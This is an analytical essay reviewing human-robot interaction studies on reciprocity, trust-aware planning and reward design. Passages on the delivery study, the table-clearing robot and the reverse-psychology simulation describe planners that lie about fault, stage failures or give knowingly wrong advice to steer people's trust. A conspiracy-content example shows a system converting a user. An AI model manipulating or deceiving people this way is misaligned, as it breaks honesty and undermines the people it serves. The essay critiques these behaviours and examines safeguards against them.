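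The researchers interpret the first figure as meaning that people were 10.42 times more likely to help, but it is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If p is the probability of helping, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 10.42 gives 2.605, which is a probability of 2.605 / 3.605, or 72%, about 3.6 times the original 20%.

The ratio of probabilities also depends on where the person starts. The regression includes a separate baseline for each participant, so the odds ratio compares people with the same underlying tendency to help. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of people:

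| Chance of helping a robot that does not help | Chance of helping one that does | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 8.8 |
| 20% | 72% | 3.6 |
| 60% | 94% | 1.6 |
| Average: 27% | Average: 61% | 2.2 |

Everyone's odds rise by a factor of 10.42, but the average chance of helping only a little more than doubles.

The real effect was probably of a similar size. The data for the two conditions with a helpful robot come from Hu, Akash and colleagues (2024), *Prosocial Acts Towards AI Shaped By Reciprocation And Awareness*. When participants could free the robot, they did so in 45% of rounds if nothing flashed and in 54% if the rooms of trapped players flashed. Between 22% and 31% of them freed the robot at their first opportunity, before it had done anything for them, so people with an unhelpful robot probably helped more often than the roughly 5% of the time that a tenfold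 difference in likelihood would imply. Zahedi and colleagues also print their regression with the logarithm of the probability on the left, where a model that gives odds ratios should have the logarithm of the odds, but this is probably a slip in the notation.

The comparison between helpful and unhelpful robots was not fully randomised. Hu and colleagues recruited the 341 people in the helpful conditions for two earlier studies, and Zahedi and colleagues later added 199 people whose robot never helped. The groups could therefore differ in ways unrelated to the robot, though recruitment differences alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

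### Willingness, attention or know-how?

A more reliable comparison is possible within the earlier data, because Hu and colleagues randomly assigned the schedules that determined who got trapped when. By the second round, the robot had freed some people, while others had only had a chance to free it. In the third round, some had been freed once and others twice.

| Round and history | Freed the robot, no flashing | Freed the robot, with flashing |
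|---|---|---|
| Round 2, not yet freed by the robot | 25% | 31% |
| Round 2, freed once | 35% | 41% |
| Round 3, freed once | 44% | 51% |
| Round 3, freed twice | 53% | 68% |

In each of the four comparisons, the people the robot had freed more often were more likely to free it. Each group had only about 27 to 59 people, so any one of the gaps could be due to chance.

But being freed may do more than make someone grateful. It also teaches them that players can get trapped and that entering a trapped player's room frees them, neither of which the tutorial explains. When Hu and colleagues asked people without flashing rooms why they had not helped, 35% of the answers were that they had not noticed the robot was stuck, and 9% that they did not know how to help. People the robot ignores learn what being trapped is like, but not how to end it.

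Still, people's explanations suggest that reciprocity matters. It was the most common reason for helping, at 41%, followed by seeing the game as a collaboration, at 28%. Only 3% said they were thinking of help they might need later. People whom the robot had freed in the previous round also went to rescue it sooner, after collecting about two fewer tokens of their own. This suggests that the robot's help affected their priorities as well as their knowledge of the rules, though someone who understands the game better might also react faster.

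The flashing seems to have worked mainly by attracting attention. When rooms flashed, not noticing accounted for only 10% of the reasons for not helping. Hu and colleagues found strong evidence that people helped more in the flashing version, whereas Zahedi and colleagues' larger analysis did not find a significant effect of signalling. These results are compatible because the larger analysis's interval, 0.94 to 3.22, includes a substantial benefit. In Hu and colleagues' version, the person's own room also flashed when the person was trapped, so those data do not isolate the effect of the robot's signal.

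The researchers labelled the four hidden states non-prosocial, low-prosocial, mid-prosocial and high-prosocial based on the fitted transitions. They do not report the fitted probabilities, so readers cannot check how often a person in each state helps or how much a rescue by the robot changes their state.

The model's only data about the person is whether they helped, so it can't distinguish someone who would gladly free the robot but hasn't noticed that it is trapped from someone who has noticed and doesn't care. If a rescue teaches the first person how the game works, the model may record a rise in prosociality. The model could still predict what people do in this game well enough, but it would be a poor guide to a workplace where everyone already knows how to help the robot, because the robot could not increase help there by teaching people the rules.

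Explaining trapping and freeing in the tutorial would largely separate these effects. If people still helped a helpful robot much more often than an unhelpful one, the difference would have to come mostly from their attitude toward the robot or the game.

### Five robots over nine rounds

Zahedi and colleagues tested the planner with 100 new people, assigning 20 to each of five versions of the robot. Everyone played nine rounds, in which the robot and the person took turns being trapped. If the notation means the same as in the first experiment, the robot was trapped in five rounds, including the first, and the person in four.

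The researchers computed the learned policy with SARSOP, taking into account the costs of helping and signalling and the rewards assigned to the four states. They compared it with these alternatives:

- A robot that always helps and always signals.
- A robot that never does either.
- A myopic robot, which uses the same model but considers only the immediate reward and the person's expected state one step later.
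- A reciprocating robot, which frees the person only if they helped it last time, and signals only if they did not.

The table compares each alternative with the learned policy. Team score is the total number of tokens the person and the robot collected per round. Human help is the share of opportunities in which people freed the robot.

| Robot | Team score | p | Human help | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
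| Always helps and signals | +0.03 | 1.0 | −8 points | 0.29 |
| Reciprocates | −5.19 | 0.01 | −4 points | 0.84 |
| Myopic | −6.13 | 0.001 | −18 points | 0.0003 |
| Never helps or signals | −12.96 | below 0.001 | −17 points | 0.0006 |

The learned policy had a significantly higher team score than the reciprocating, myopic and never-helping robots. People also helped it significantly more than they helped the myopic and never-helping robots. It did not differ significantly from the always-helping robot on either measure, or from the reciprocating robot in how much people helped. The researchers write that their policy did better than all the baselines on every measure, but the always-helping robot had a very slightly higher team score.

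Team score is a poor measure of whether the robot made people more willing to help. When the robot frees a person, that person can go back to collecting tokens, so the score rises even if their attitude stays the same. This probably explains most of the score gap between the learned policy and the reciprocating robot, since people helped both about equally often.

The reciprocating robot was also at a disadvantage because, if it was trapped in the first round, its choice in the second depended on whether the person had helped. In Hu and colleagues' studies, 69% to 78% of people did not help a robot that had not yet helped them. In the version without flashing, at least a third of those who explained why said they had not noticed. The reciprocating robot treats this inattention as a refusal and leaves the person trapped. A fairer version would free the person the first time and reciprocate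 after that.

The pairwise p-values may also be unreliable. They come from Tukey's test, which corrects for making many comparisons. An overall test of whether human help differed between the five robots gave p = 0.026. On the same data, Tukey's test could not give any pair a p-value much below 0.01, yet two of the reported values are 0.0003 and 0.0006. The pairwise tests must therefore have used different data, perhaps by counting every round as a separate observation. That would overstate the evidence, because one person's rounds are not independent.

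The overall test used only the first and last rounds, so a test of each person's average over the whole game might be more sensitive. We can get rough p-values by combining the error from the overall tests with the reported differences. By this estimate, only the difference in team score from the never-helping robot is clearly significant. The p-values for team score are about 0.2 against the reciprocating robot and 0.09 against the myopic one. For human help, they are about 0.05 against the myopic robot and 0.08 against the never-helping one. The researchers could settle the question by analysing one average per person.

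Zahedi and colleagues also say that their policy makes people helpful faster. People helped more in the last round than in the first (p < 0.001), but the increase did not differ significantly between the robots (p = 0.18). The robots' cumulative token totals diverged significantly over time, but that happens whenever one robot's team earns more per round, even if nobody's behaviour changes. The remaining evidence is that the robot's belief moved towards the high-prosocial state faster under the learned policy. That belief is computed from the fitted model, so it can't confirm that the model describes people accurately.

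### How many costly actions did the planner save?

The researchers acknowledge that their learned policy and the always-helping robot have similar team scores. They argue that the learned policy is still better because it needs fewer helping and signalling actions. This would be an advantage for a robot that has to interrupt its own work to help. But they don't report how many times either robot helped or signalled in the experiment.

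Under the schedule described above, the always-helping robot acts in all nine rounds, with four rescues and five signals. The learned policy can't take more of these actions than that, but the similar scores suggest that it skipped few rescues, because a person left trapped loses most of the round.

If a rescue adds the same number of tokens to the team score whether it frees the person or the robot, the differences in score and human help in the table imply that each rescue is worth roughly 26 tokens. They also imply that the learned policy skipped about one rescue in ten, or 0.4 of the four per participant. Skipping two of the four would have put it almost 5 tokens per round behind, even with the extra help it received. With 20 people per robot, this estimate is uncertain, and the true number skipped per participant could easily be zero or more than one.

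The learned policy may have avoided more signals, though we can't tell from the scores. It is less clear how much avoiding them matters. The researchers gave signalling the same penalty as helping because they considered the interruptions comparable. In this game, a trapped robot can't do much else, so flashing its room takes little time away from its task. In an office, frequent requests for help could annoy people, which would make avoiding unnecessary signals more useful.

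The p-value of 1.0 also does not prove that the two robots perform equally well. Even if the reported tests are correct, the team scores could differ by about 4 tokens per round in either direction. To support the claim of equal performance with fewer actions, the researchers would need to report the number of actions and choose in advance how small a difference in score counts as equal.

### Help begets help without a planner

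People returned favours to machines long before anyone built such a planner. In an experiment Fogg and Nass published in 1997, people worked with either a more helpful or a less helpful computer, then had the chance to help it create a colour palette. Those who had worked with the more helpful computer gave it more help. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) reports that in later experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum Game, people generally preferred human partners but reciprocated equally towards humans and robots.

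A favour from a physical robot can have the same effect. In *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, a 2024 experiment with 72 people, a humanoid robot called Pepper asked participants to buy raffle tickets. They were more likely to agree if Pepper had done them a favour first.

People may even reciprocate when the robot is acting at random. In *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games*, Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross (2023) had 70 people play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a small robot called Cozmo. In each round, both players chose to share coins or keep them. Cozmo shared in half the rounds, in random order, but 24 participants thought it was responding to their choices.

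In the researchers' regression, a typical participant in the game with higher rewards for cooperation shared about 30% of the time after Cozmo had kept its coins and 42% after it had shared (p = 0.046). The effect was close to zero in the game with lower rewards, so the regression does not support the researchers' conclusion that people reciprocated regardless of the rewards. The difference between the games was not significant (p = 0.097), so the result is weak evidence both for reciprocity in general and for its dependence on rewards.

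*Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents* (Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison to the planner. The study used a similar token game with 401 people, but participants met a different player in each of four rounds. Some of these players were robots, and others were recordings that participants believed were real people. The robots always helped and had no model of the person.

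| What happened in rounds 1 and 2 | Freed the other player in round 3 | Freed the other player in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots freed the person, who then met trapped robots | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| The person met only trapped robots | 32.9% | 35.7% |
| Robots freed the person, who then met trapped humans | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| The person met only trapped humans | 34.3% | 37.3% |

A robot's help made people more likely to help other robots, and even more likely to help other humans. Since people never met the same player twice, they were not repaying a particular robot. They may have learned a norm of helping or learned how the game works. People in the comparison groups were never trapped, so they had less chance to discover how to free someone.

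Hu and colleagues repeated the 2025 analysis without 45 people who had never helped and who said they had not noticed the problem or had not known how to help. The effect remained, which suggests that know-how does not explain all of it, though people may not always recognise or report what they failed to understand. People who had never been freed also helped robots more as the game went on, from 25.7% in the first round to 35.7% in the fourth. A planner could therefore wrongly attribute an increase in help to its own actions when the increase came from ordinary learning.

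Whether people realise the robot has helped them may also matter. *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, a 2025 experiment, found that people trusted an agent more and felt more empathy towards it when it explicitly told them it had helped. A short message after a rescue might therefore be an alternative to more elaborate planning.

### Where the rule stops working

The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. The penalty may depend on who benefits. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found no difference in reciprocity towards humans and machines when a human eventually received the machine's earnings. A delivery robot might therefore get more help if people think of the customer waiting for the parcel.

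*Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) studied indirect reciprocity, in which people reward generosity towards others. Participants could give a token, which doubled in value, to a person or bot that had or had not given one to a third party. They gave to generous bots 43% of the time and to selfish bots 11% or 12% of the time, so a good reputation helped. But they gave to generous people 63% to 68% of the time. In a second experiment, participants were less likely to think that bots deserved help. Children also appear to respond to a robot's reputation. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) found that indirect reciprocity extends to children and robots playing coordination games.

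Harrell and Traeger also cite earlier work in which agents that were generous to everyone undermined cooperation. Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper describes experiments in which people trusted an AI partner as much as a human one but took more advantage of its kindness. Always helping could be a bad policy in such situations, and a robot that recognised who was exploiting it could do better. Five or nine rounds of a game with fixed pay may be too few for this problem to appear.

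A planner could also be useful without making anyone more helpful in general, by choosing whom to ask and when. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, used data from an online study to predict how helpful people would be to a robot in an office. The robot may annoy people if it asks too often and fail at its task if it asks too rarely.

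For the token game, the evidence does not yet show that the hidden-state model adds anything to the rule "free the person whenever they are trapped". The most useful missing comparison is with a robot that always frees the person but never signals. It would need no model or planner, and it would avoid all five signals over nine rounds. To test whether the learned policy withholds the right actions, researchers could compare it with a robot that makes the same number of rescues and signals at random times. If the model correctly predicts when a rescue or a signal will make a difference, people should help the planning robot more than the random one.

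## How is task progress weighed against the effect on the person?

A planner maximises the reward its designer defines, so the designer decides how much the person matters. A task-only reward measures results such as points or seconds, so the person's trust matters only if it improves those results. A state reward gives the robot credit for the person's trust or helpfulness, even if the task goes no better. The robots that cleared tables, collected objects and advised on armour had task-only rewards, while the robot in the rescue game had a state reward.

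### Trust as a means to an end

When the reward counts only task progress, high trust can be worth more or less than low trust. In the armour study by Akash and colleagues, for example, high trust saves time when the robot recommends heavy armour but loses time when it recommends light armour.

The reward uses a weight, ζ, to trade good decisions against fast ones. Workload enters the reward only through response speed, so a designer who raises ζ to get better decisions also makes the person's mental strain count for less. High workload slows the average response by 2.27 seconds, which lowers the weighted reward by 1.13 at ζ = 0.50 but by only 0.11 at ζ = 0.95, although the person is under the same strain. A designer who wanted to protect people from overload would have to add a separate term for it.

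A task-only reward does not separately reward keeping the person's trust, so the simulated table-clearing robot dropped bottles on purpose when being distrusted increased its reward.

### The reward in the rescue game

Zahedi and colleagues reward the robot at each event for the person's state and subtract the cost of its action:

R(s, a) = exp(r · x_s) − exp(r · 45) − cost(a)

Helping and signalling each cost 15, and doing nothing costs 0. The score x_s is 45 for the non-prosocial state, 48 for low-prosocial, 56 for mid-prosocial and 67 for high-prosocial. The constant exp(r · 45) sets the value of the lowest state to zero. It has no effect on the policy, because it lowers the reward of every state equally. The designer chooses r, which controls how steeply the reward rises:

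| r | Low-prosocial | Mid-prosocial | High-prosocial | Shift that repays one rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Impossible |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 8.5 | Impossible |
| 0.06 | 2.9 | 13.9 | 40.8 | 37 percentage points |
| 0.08 | 9.9 | 51.6 | 176 | 9 percentage points |
| 0.09 | 17.8 | 97.1 | 358 | 4 percentage points |

The last column assumes that a rescue moves some people from the lowest state to the highest and that the effect lasts for one event. At r = 0.04, even a rescue that always worked would gain only 8.5 and lose 15. At r = 0.08, a rescue breaks even if it works on one person in twelve. Longer-lasting effects make up for the loss more easily.

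In a sensitivity analysis, the researchers computed policies for these five values of r and for action costs of 0, 5, 15 and 30. They then simulated two events: the person was trapped in the first and the robot in the second. Helping became the dominant choice only at r = 0.08 and above. When the reward differences were small or the action cost of helping was high, the robot left the person trapped. After a rescue, the robot was more likely to signal in the second event, especially when r was at least 0.06 and the action cost of signalling was fairly low. Because the reward depends on the state the person is already in, a signal with an action cost could not have increased the total reward if the plan had ended with the second event. The planner must therefore have included benefits beyond the two simulated events.

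The experiment with people used r = 0.06, which is below the level where helping dominated. The robot may still have helped, because it was trapped first and had already seen one response before its first chance to free the person. But r = 0.06 is close to the value where the policy flips, which makes the unreported number of skipped rescues more important.

The scores x are the total tokens that teams collected when the person was in each state, so the reward for "prosociality" is an exponentially scaled measure of productivity. The steps from non-prosocial to mid-prosocial and from mid-prosocial to high-prosocial each correspond to 11 more tokens. At r = 0.06, the reward rises by 13.9 for the first step and 26.9 for the second. The designer chose to make the second step worth about twice as much, and nothing in the token data requires this. The action penalty of 15 represents interruption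 time, which has no fixed exchange rate with tokens or their exponentials.

The reward also leaves out the tokens that players collect during a round, so the robot gets no direct credit for freeing someone, only for making them more prosocial. If the model predicted that a person would be equally helpful either way, the best policy would save the 15 and leave them trapped. This could happen to people who are already reliably helpful, which seems a poor way to treat them. Adding each round's tokens to the reward would fix this. It might also make the robot help nearly every time, since a rescue seems to be worth roughly 26 tokens to the team.

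### Weighing a rider against a bystander

The robot in the rescue game affects one person, but a vehicle also affects people who never chose to use it. *Toward Informed AV Decision-Making* (Zahedi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) models a self-driving scooter that meets delivery robots on a pavement, where no formal rule settles who goes first. In the study, 300 people watched videos from the rider's point of view. After each encounter, they rated their well-being in seven questions and their trust in the scooter in one. When the scooter had to choose whether to yield, participants first said what they wanted it to do.

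Participants reported higher well-being when the delivery robot yielded to them, and more trust when the scooter yielded to the delivery robot. Both ratings were higher when the scooter did what the participant wanted. The researchers used these data to fit a model that infers the rider's state from events. It chose the correct one of six bands 77% of the time for well-being and 67% of the time for trust.

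They then computed the best action for three rewards. If the reward is the rider's well-being or the rider's trust, the scooter should yield when it knows nothing about the rider. Under either of these rewards, if it knows what the rider wants, it should do that, whatever the effect on the other road user. The third reward sums the well-being of the rider and the other road user and includes the cost of yielding, such as extra fuel. The researchers say they want to balance well-being and trust against these other concerns, but this combined reward has no term for trust.

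With the combined reward, the scooter should yield if the extra cost of yielding is below about 0.2, and usually should not if it is above. This implies that yielding raises the sum of the two well-being scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.2. To use this rule, a designer would have to decide how much fuel or delay is worth 0.2 units of someone's well-being. The printed formula adds the cost instead of subtracting it, which would make yielding more attractive as its cost rose, but the policy the researchers describe is consistent with subtracting it.

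The other road user in the videos was a delivery robot, so the researchers had no ratings of a bystander's well-being. They assumed that the scooter's behaviour affects a bystander just as the robot's behaviour affected the rider. A pedestrian who has to step aside for a scooter may feel quite differently from a rider whose scooter has to wait, so the model would need ratings from pedestrians before a real vehicle used it. The researchers also have not yet tested the policies on people.

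### What can a robot do to keep someone's trust?

Trustworthy behaviour usually earns trust, but a robot given a state reward for trust can also gain or keep trust in other ways. Chen and colleagues computed a trust-maximising policy for the table-clearing robot that usually drops the glass. Under this policy, the robot reaches for the glass first, so that people either step in before they can see it fail or have little trust to lose if they let it continue.

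A more troubling example uses data from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. Participants in an online hospital simulation sorted medicines while robots delivered them. For each of 60 deliveries, they either sent a robot on its own or steered it by hand. The robots succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial such as "I didn't make a mistake."

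The researchers recruited 19 people and fitted an input-output hidden Markov model to data from 16 of them. The first two columns of numbers below are the fitted probabilities. The other two show the probability of high trust on the next delivery if the robot's belief b is 0.2 or 0.8. This belief already accounts for the person having sent the robot.

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust turns high | Next belief from b = 0.2 | Next belief from b = 0.8 |
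|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

A robot that maximises trust on the next delivery would use only two of these messages. Denial leaves a belief of 0.88b, so it always beats the short explanation. The long explanation leaves 0.74b + 0.10(1 − b), or 0.10 + 0.64b, which always beats the apology. The two are equal when

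0.88b = 0.10 + 0.64b, or b = 0.10 / 0.24 ≈ 0.42

Above 0.42, the robot would deny fault. Planning further ahead would not change this, because the robot learns nothing about the person by sending a message. The best message is therefore always the one that leaves the highest chance of high trust.

The robot's belief that a participant has high trust can reach the threshold quickly. In the fitted model, this probability starts at 0.06 for a new participant. It rises to 0.11 if they send the robot on a simple delivery, because people with high trust always do so and people with low trust do so only 51% of the time. If the delivery succeeds, the probability rises to 0.30, and if the participant then sends the robot again, it rises to 0.45. If that second delivery fails, the trust-maximising robot blames someone else.

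This trust would also lower the participants' scores. A successful robot delivery earns 50 points and a failed one loses 100. Sending the robot earns 12.5 points on average, while steering by hand earns 30. High trust makes people send the robot more often, so they earn about 8 points less per delivery than they would with low trust. A planner with a task-only reward would therefore try to reduce trust in this game, while one with a state reward would lie to preserve it. The points don't count the time and effort of steering by hand, so real hospital staff might reasonably prefer to send the robot.

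The threshold of 0.42 is a rough estimate. Sixteen people made 960 deliveries, so there were at most about 240 failures to divide among four messages and two hidden trust levels. If the long explanation restored low trust with probability 0.05 instead of 0.10, the threshold would fall to 0.26.

Other studies give less reason to expect denial to work. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes experiments in which denial did worse than an apology that accepted the blame, and in some conditions worse than no repair. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations, apologies and promises are the most effective strategies. Denial may have worked in the delivery study because the participants could not check it.

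The delivery researchers consider it acceptable for a robot to deny fault when the denial is true, as a human colleague might, but they advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault. Their model doesn't record whether a denial is true, so a planner that uses it cannot distinguish true denials from false ones. The designer would have to remove denial from the robot's options whenever the robot is at fault.

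That rule would lose little trust. Without denial, the trust-maximising robot gives a short explanation above b = 0.53 and a long one below. Starting from b = 0.8, it ends at 0.66 instead of 0.70. The explanations also have to be true. In one of the study's long explanations, the robot says that a staff member has cleaned its camera and that the mistake won't happen again. A planner could choose that explanation even if nobody had touched the camera.

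### When a reward for trust makes the robot more honest

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows in simulation that a robot rewarded only for the task can learn to manipulate people, and that adding a reward for trust reduces the manipulation. The robot scans 15 sites for threats and recommends whether a person should wear protective gear at each one. In one version, people with low trust tend to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. A robot rewarded only for saving time and preventing injuries then gives distrustful people advice it expects to be wrong, so that they do the right thing. Each wrong recommendation lowers their trust further, which makes them more likely to do the opposite of the next one.

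The robot has no reason to manipulate people in a second version, where those who distrust it ignore it and use their own judgement. The manipulation therefore comes from the combination of the reward and the model of the person, so a designer who checked only the reward would miss it.

The researchers' remedy is a bonus for gaining trust:

R_total(k) = R_task(k) + λ(k) if the robot gains trust at site k, with λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

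The bonus falls from about 30 at the first site to almost nothing at the last. With this reward, the robot gives honest advice in most situations when several sites remain, but it still manipulates people at the last one.

When initial trust was 0.67 and the robot's sensor was accurate, the bonus barely changed the average mission score, which went from −798 to −801. When initial trust was 0.33, the score fell from −768 to −833, and final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. The bonus also gave some protection against a wrong model. When the robot expected distrustful people to do the opposite but they ignored it, the bonus raised the score from −809 to −763.

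The bonus works because people in this simulation gain trust only when the robot's recommendation matches the actual threat. Rewarding trust therefore rewards the robot for being right. In the delivery study, the robot can keep people's trust by choosing its words, so the same kind of reward encourages it to lie.

### When does influence become manipulation?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. This definition covers both a false denial and a staged failure, which makes people think the robot is less capable than it is. The thermal images in the armour study are far from deceptive. They may lower someone's trust, but they do so by giving the person evidence to judge.

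The rescue robot is harder to classify. Freeing the person benefits them and creates no false belief, but the robot does it to change them, and they don't know this. That probably isn't manipulation under the definition above, though it might be under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. According to the report, researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

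*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) traces intentional manipulation mainly to the design phase, when designers make compliance or acceptance part of a system's objectives. By this standard, a state reward for trust deserves suspicion even before the robot is used.

In the trust models, the person's state affects what they do, but a point is worth the same to everyone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, also determine how the person judges what happens. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, so a system that changes the person's state also changes the standard for judging that change.

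In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first rates this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the best policy for any plan longer than two steps is to convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such content, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so.

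Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. Using the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, even if they would have changed for good reasons. Using their final preferences rewards the system for changing them by any means. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people but keeps others, such as the incentive to use clickbait, which gains attention immediately and loses trust later. A false denial may work similarly, but planning further ahead would not stop the delivery robot from using one, because the fitted model doesn't include the possibility that people find out.

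One of their own proposals is to allow influence only if it is unambiguously desirable. A policy π passes if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state the person could reach:

E[Σ_t R_θ | π] ≥ E[Σ_t R_θ | inaction] for every θ

The sum is over the steps of the interaction. The rescue robot might pass this test if we count the robot that never helps or signals as inaction. Even someone who puts no value on helping would probably accept a few detours in exchange for rescues, because a trapped player loses most of a round. Zahedi and colleagues could check this by comparing participants' own tokens with each robot, but they report only the team's total.

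The test is often too strict to be useful. In the conspiracy example, only inaction passes, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either permit undesirable influence or are excessively cautious. It can also be unclear what counts as inaction for a robot. In the delivery study, the robot gave one of the four messages after every failure, so the messages can't be compared with silence, which might itself make people more suspicious.

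### The case for influencing people

A robot that doesn't try to influence trust still affects it through its successes and failures, and people's initial trust can be far from what the robot's reliability warrants. The armour robot was right 70% of the time, and new participants had high trust with probability 0.87. The delivery robots succeeded 75% of the time, but new participants had high trust with probability 0.06. The two models don't define high trust in quite the same way, and the delivery participants had seen failures during practice. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that initial trust is a poor guide to a robot's reliability.

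Chen and colleagues point out that people who trust a machine too much may not step in when it makes a critical mistake, while people who trust it too little lose the benefit of what it can do, as when participants stopped the robot from moving the glass.

These harms justify making people's trust more accurate, which is different from raising it. A reward based only on the task can sometimes do this, as in the armour study, where too much and too little trust both lose time. But it can also favour inaccurate trust, as when Guo and colleagues' robot gains by making people think its advice is worse than it is. A designer can avoid this by limiting the robot to honest means of influence, such as showing its sensor readings or starting with easier objects. Influencing people is the main purpose of some systems, such as the teaching assistants and therapy chatbots that Carroll and colleagues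 mention.

Influence and trust can also conflict. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes methods in which a robot deliberately behaves unpredictably to make people comply over repeated interactions. People are more comfortable with robots whose movements they can predict, so a robot that influences them this way may gradually lose their trust.

### Limits, consent and logs

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 proposal, constrains the planner by limiting how much the robot can influence the person's preferences. It compares the person's expected preferences under the robot's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference over the interaction and the change in a single step.

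The same idea can apply to trust in the delivery study, with the long explanation as the baseline. If the robot's belief in high trust is 0.9, it falls to 0.79 after a denial and 0.68 after a long explanation, a difference of 0.12. A limit of 0.1 per step would rule out the denial. If the belief starts at 0.6, the difference is only 0.04 and the denial is allowed. The constraint limits how much the robot changes people, but it doesn't require the robot to be honest.

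Zahedi and colleagues list several safeguards for robots that shape human behaviour: telling people that the robot adapts to them, asking for consent and letting them opt out, using no more influence than necessary, limiting action costs, and keeping logs for audits. Limiting action costs does little for the person, because a denial has almost no action cost for the robot. Using no more influence than necessary would need a separate term or constraint, since their reward is always higher for a more prosocial state.

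Telling people about the robot's purpose could also change how they respond. Someone who knows the robot frees people to make them more helpful may feel less grateful for being freed. A designer who added a disclosure would have to collect new data and refit the model. If the robot then got much less help, that would suggest its influence depended partly on people not knowing its purpose.

An audit log should record the robot's actions, its belief, the other actions it could have taken, and the predicted effect of each action on the person. An auditor could then see that the delivery robot chose a false denial over a short explanation to make high trust about four percentage points more likely.

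## How well do the fitted models describe real people?

The predicted effects in an audit log are only as reliable as the model that produced them. In the object-collection pilot, quite different probabilities gave almost the same threshold, which suggests that a model can describe people badly and still lead to a good policy. But a designer who wants to use the model with other people, or to claim that the robot has raised someone's trust, needs to know whether the hidden state corresponds to anything in the person and whether the model predicts what people do next.

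### Does the hidden state match what people say?

Mangalindan and colleagues point out that most researchers who fit such models call the hidden state trust without directly justifying the name. They checked it against self-reports. Each time the robot had cleared a shelf, supervisors rated how much they trusted it on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers grouped the model's estimates of high trust by rating, took the median b of each group and fitted a logistic curve to the medians, where r is the rating:

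b = 0.885 / (1 + e^(−1.184 · (r − 2.932)))

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* does the same with ratings from 1 to 10, which participants gave after every delivery:

b = 0.964 / (1 + e^(−0.827 · (r − 4.911)))

| Self-reported trust | Estimated probability of high trust, object collection | Estimated probability of high trust, delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
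| 7 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Both curves rise, which is evidence that the hidden state is related to trust. Both papers go further and call the estimates "isomorphic" to the self-reports. Two structures are isomorphic if their elements correspond one to one and the relations between them carry over, so a person's rating could be worked out from the estimate, and the reverse. The object-collection curve is too flat at the top for this, since the estimate rises only from 0.86 to 0.88 as the rating goes from 6 to 10. Nobody gave a rating of 0, 1 or 2, so the lower half of the S-shape is extrapolation, and the researchers fitted the curve's three parameters to at most eight medians.

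Medians also don't show how much individuals differ. Suppose three people rate their trust at 5 and the model's estimates for them are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, while three others rate it at 6 and get 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The median rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the estimate is almost useless for guessing any one person's rating. Mangalindan and colleagues report more spread at the middle ratings than at the high ones.

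The delivery data cover the low ratings too, but the researchers averaged both ratings and estimates over three deliveries before taking medians. This smooths out the sudden changes after a failure, which the transition model is supposed to capture. They also excluded one participant who gave the same rating every time. If the model's estimate for that person changed, the exclusion made the match between estimates and ratings look better.

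A more informative test would correlate each person's ratings with the model's estimates over time, then check whether a simpler measure follows the ratings as closely. A count of recent failures might, because people see the same successes and failures that the model uses for its estimate. If Mangalindan and colleagues used the belief update printed in their paper, which has no correction step, their estimate is already close to such a count.

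Self-reports are also an imperfect standard. In *Does Trust Even Matter?*, Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 444 people about their trust in self-driving cars, then had 72 of them choose between a ride in one and a ride with a human driver. Regardless of the trust they had reported, 97% chose the self-driving car, which the researchers attributed to factors such as curiosity and the immediate situation. A model fitted to these choices could hardly separate trusting people from distrustful ones, because almost everyone made the same choice.

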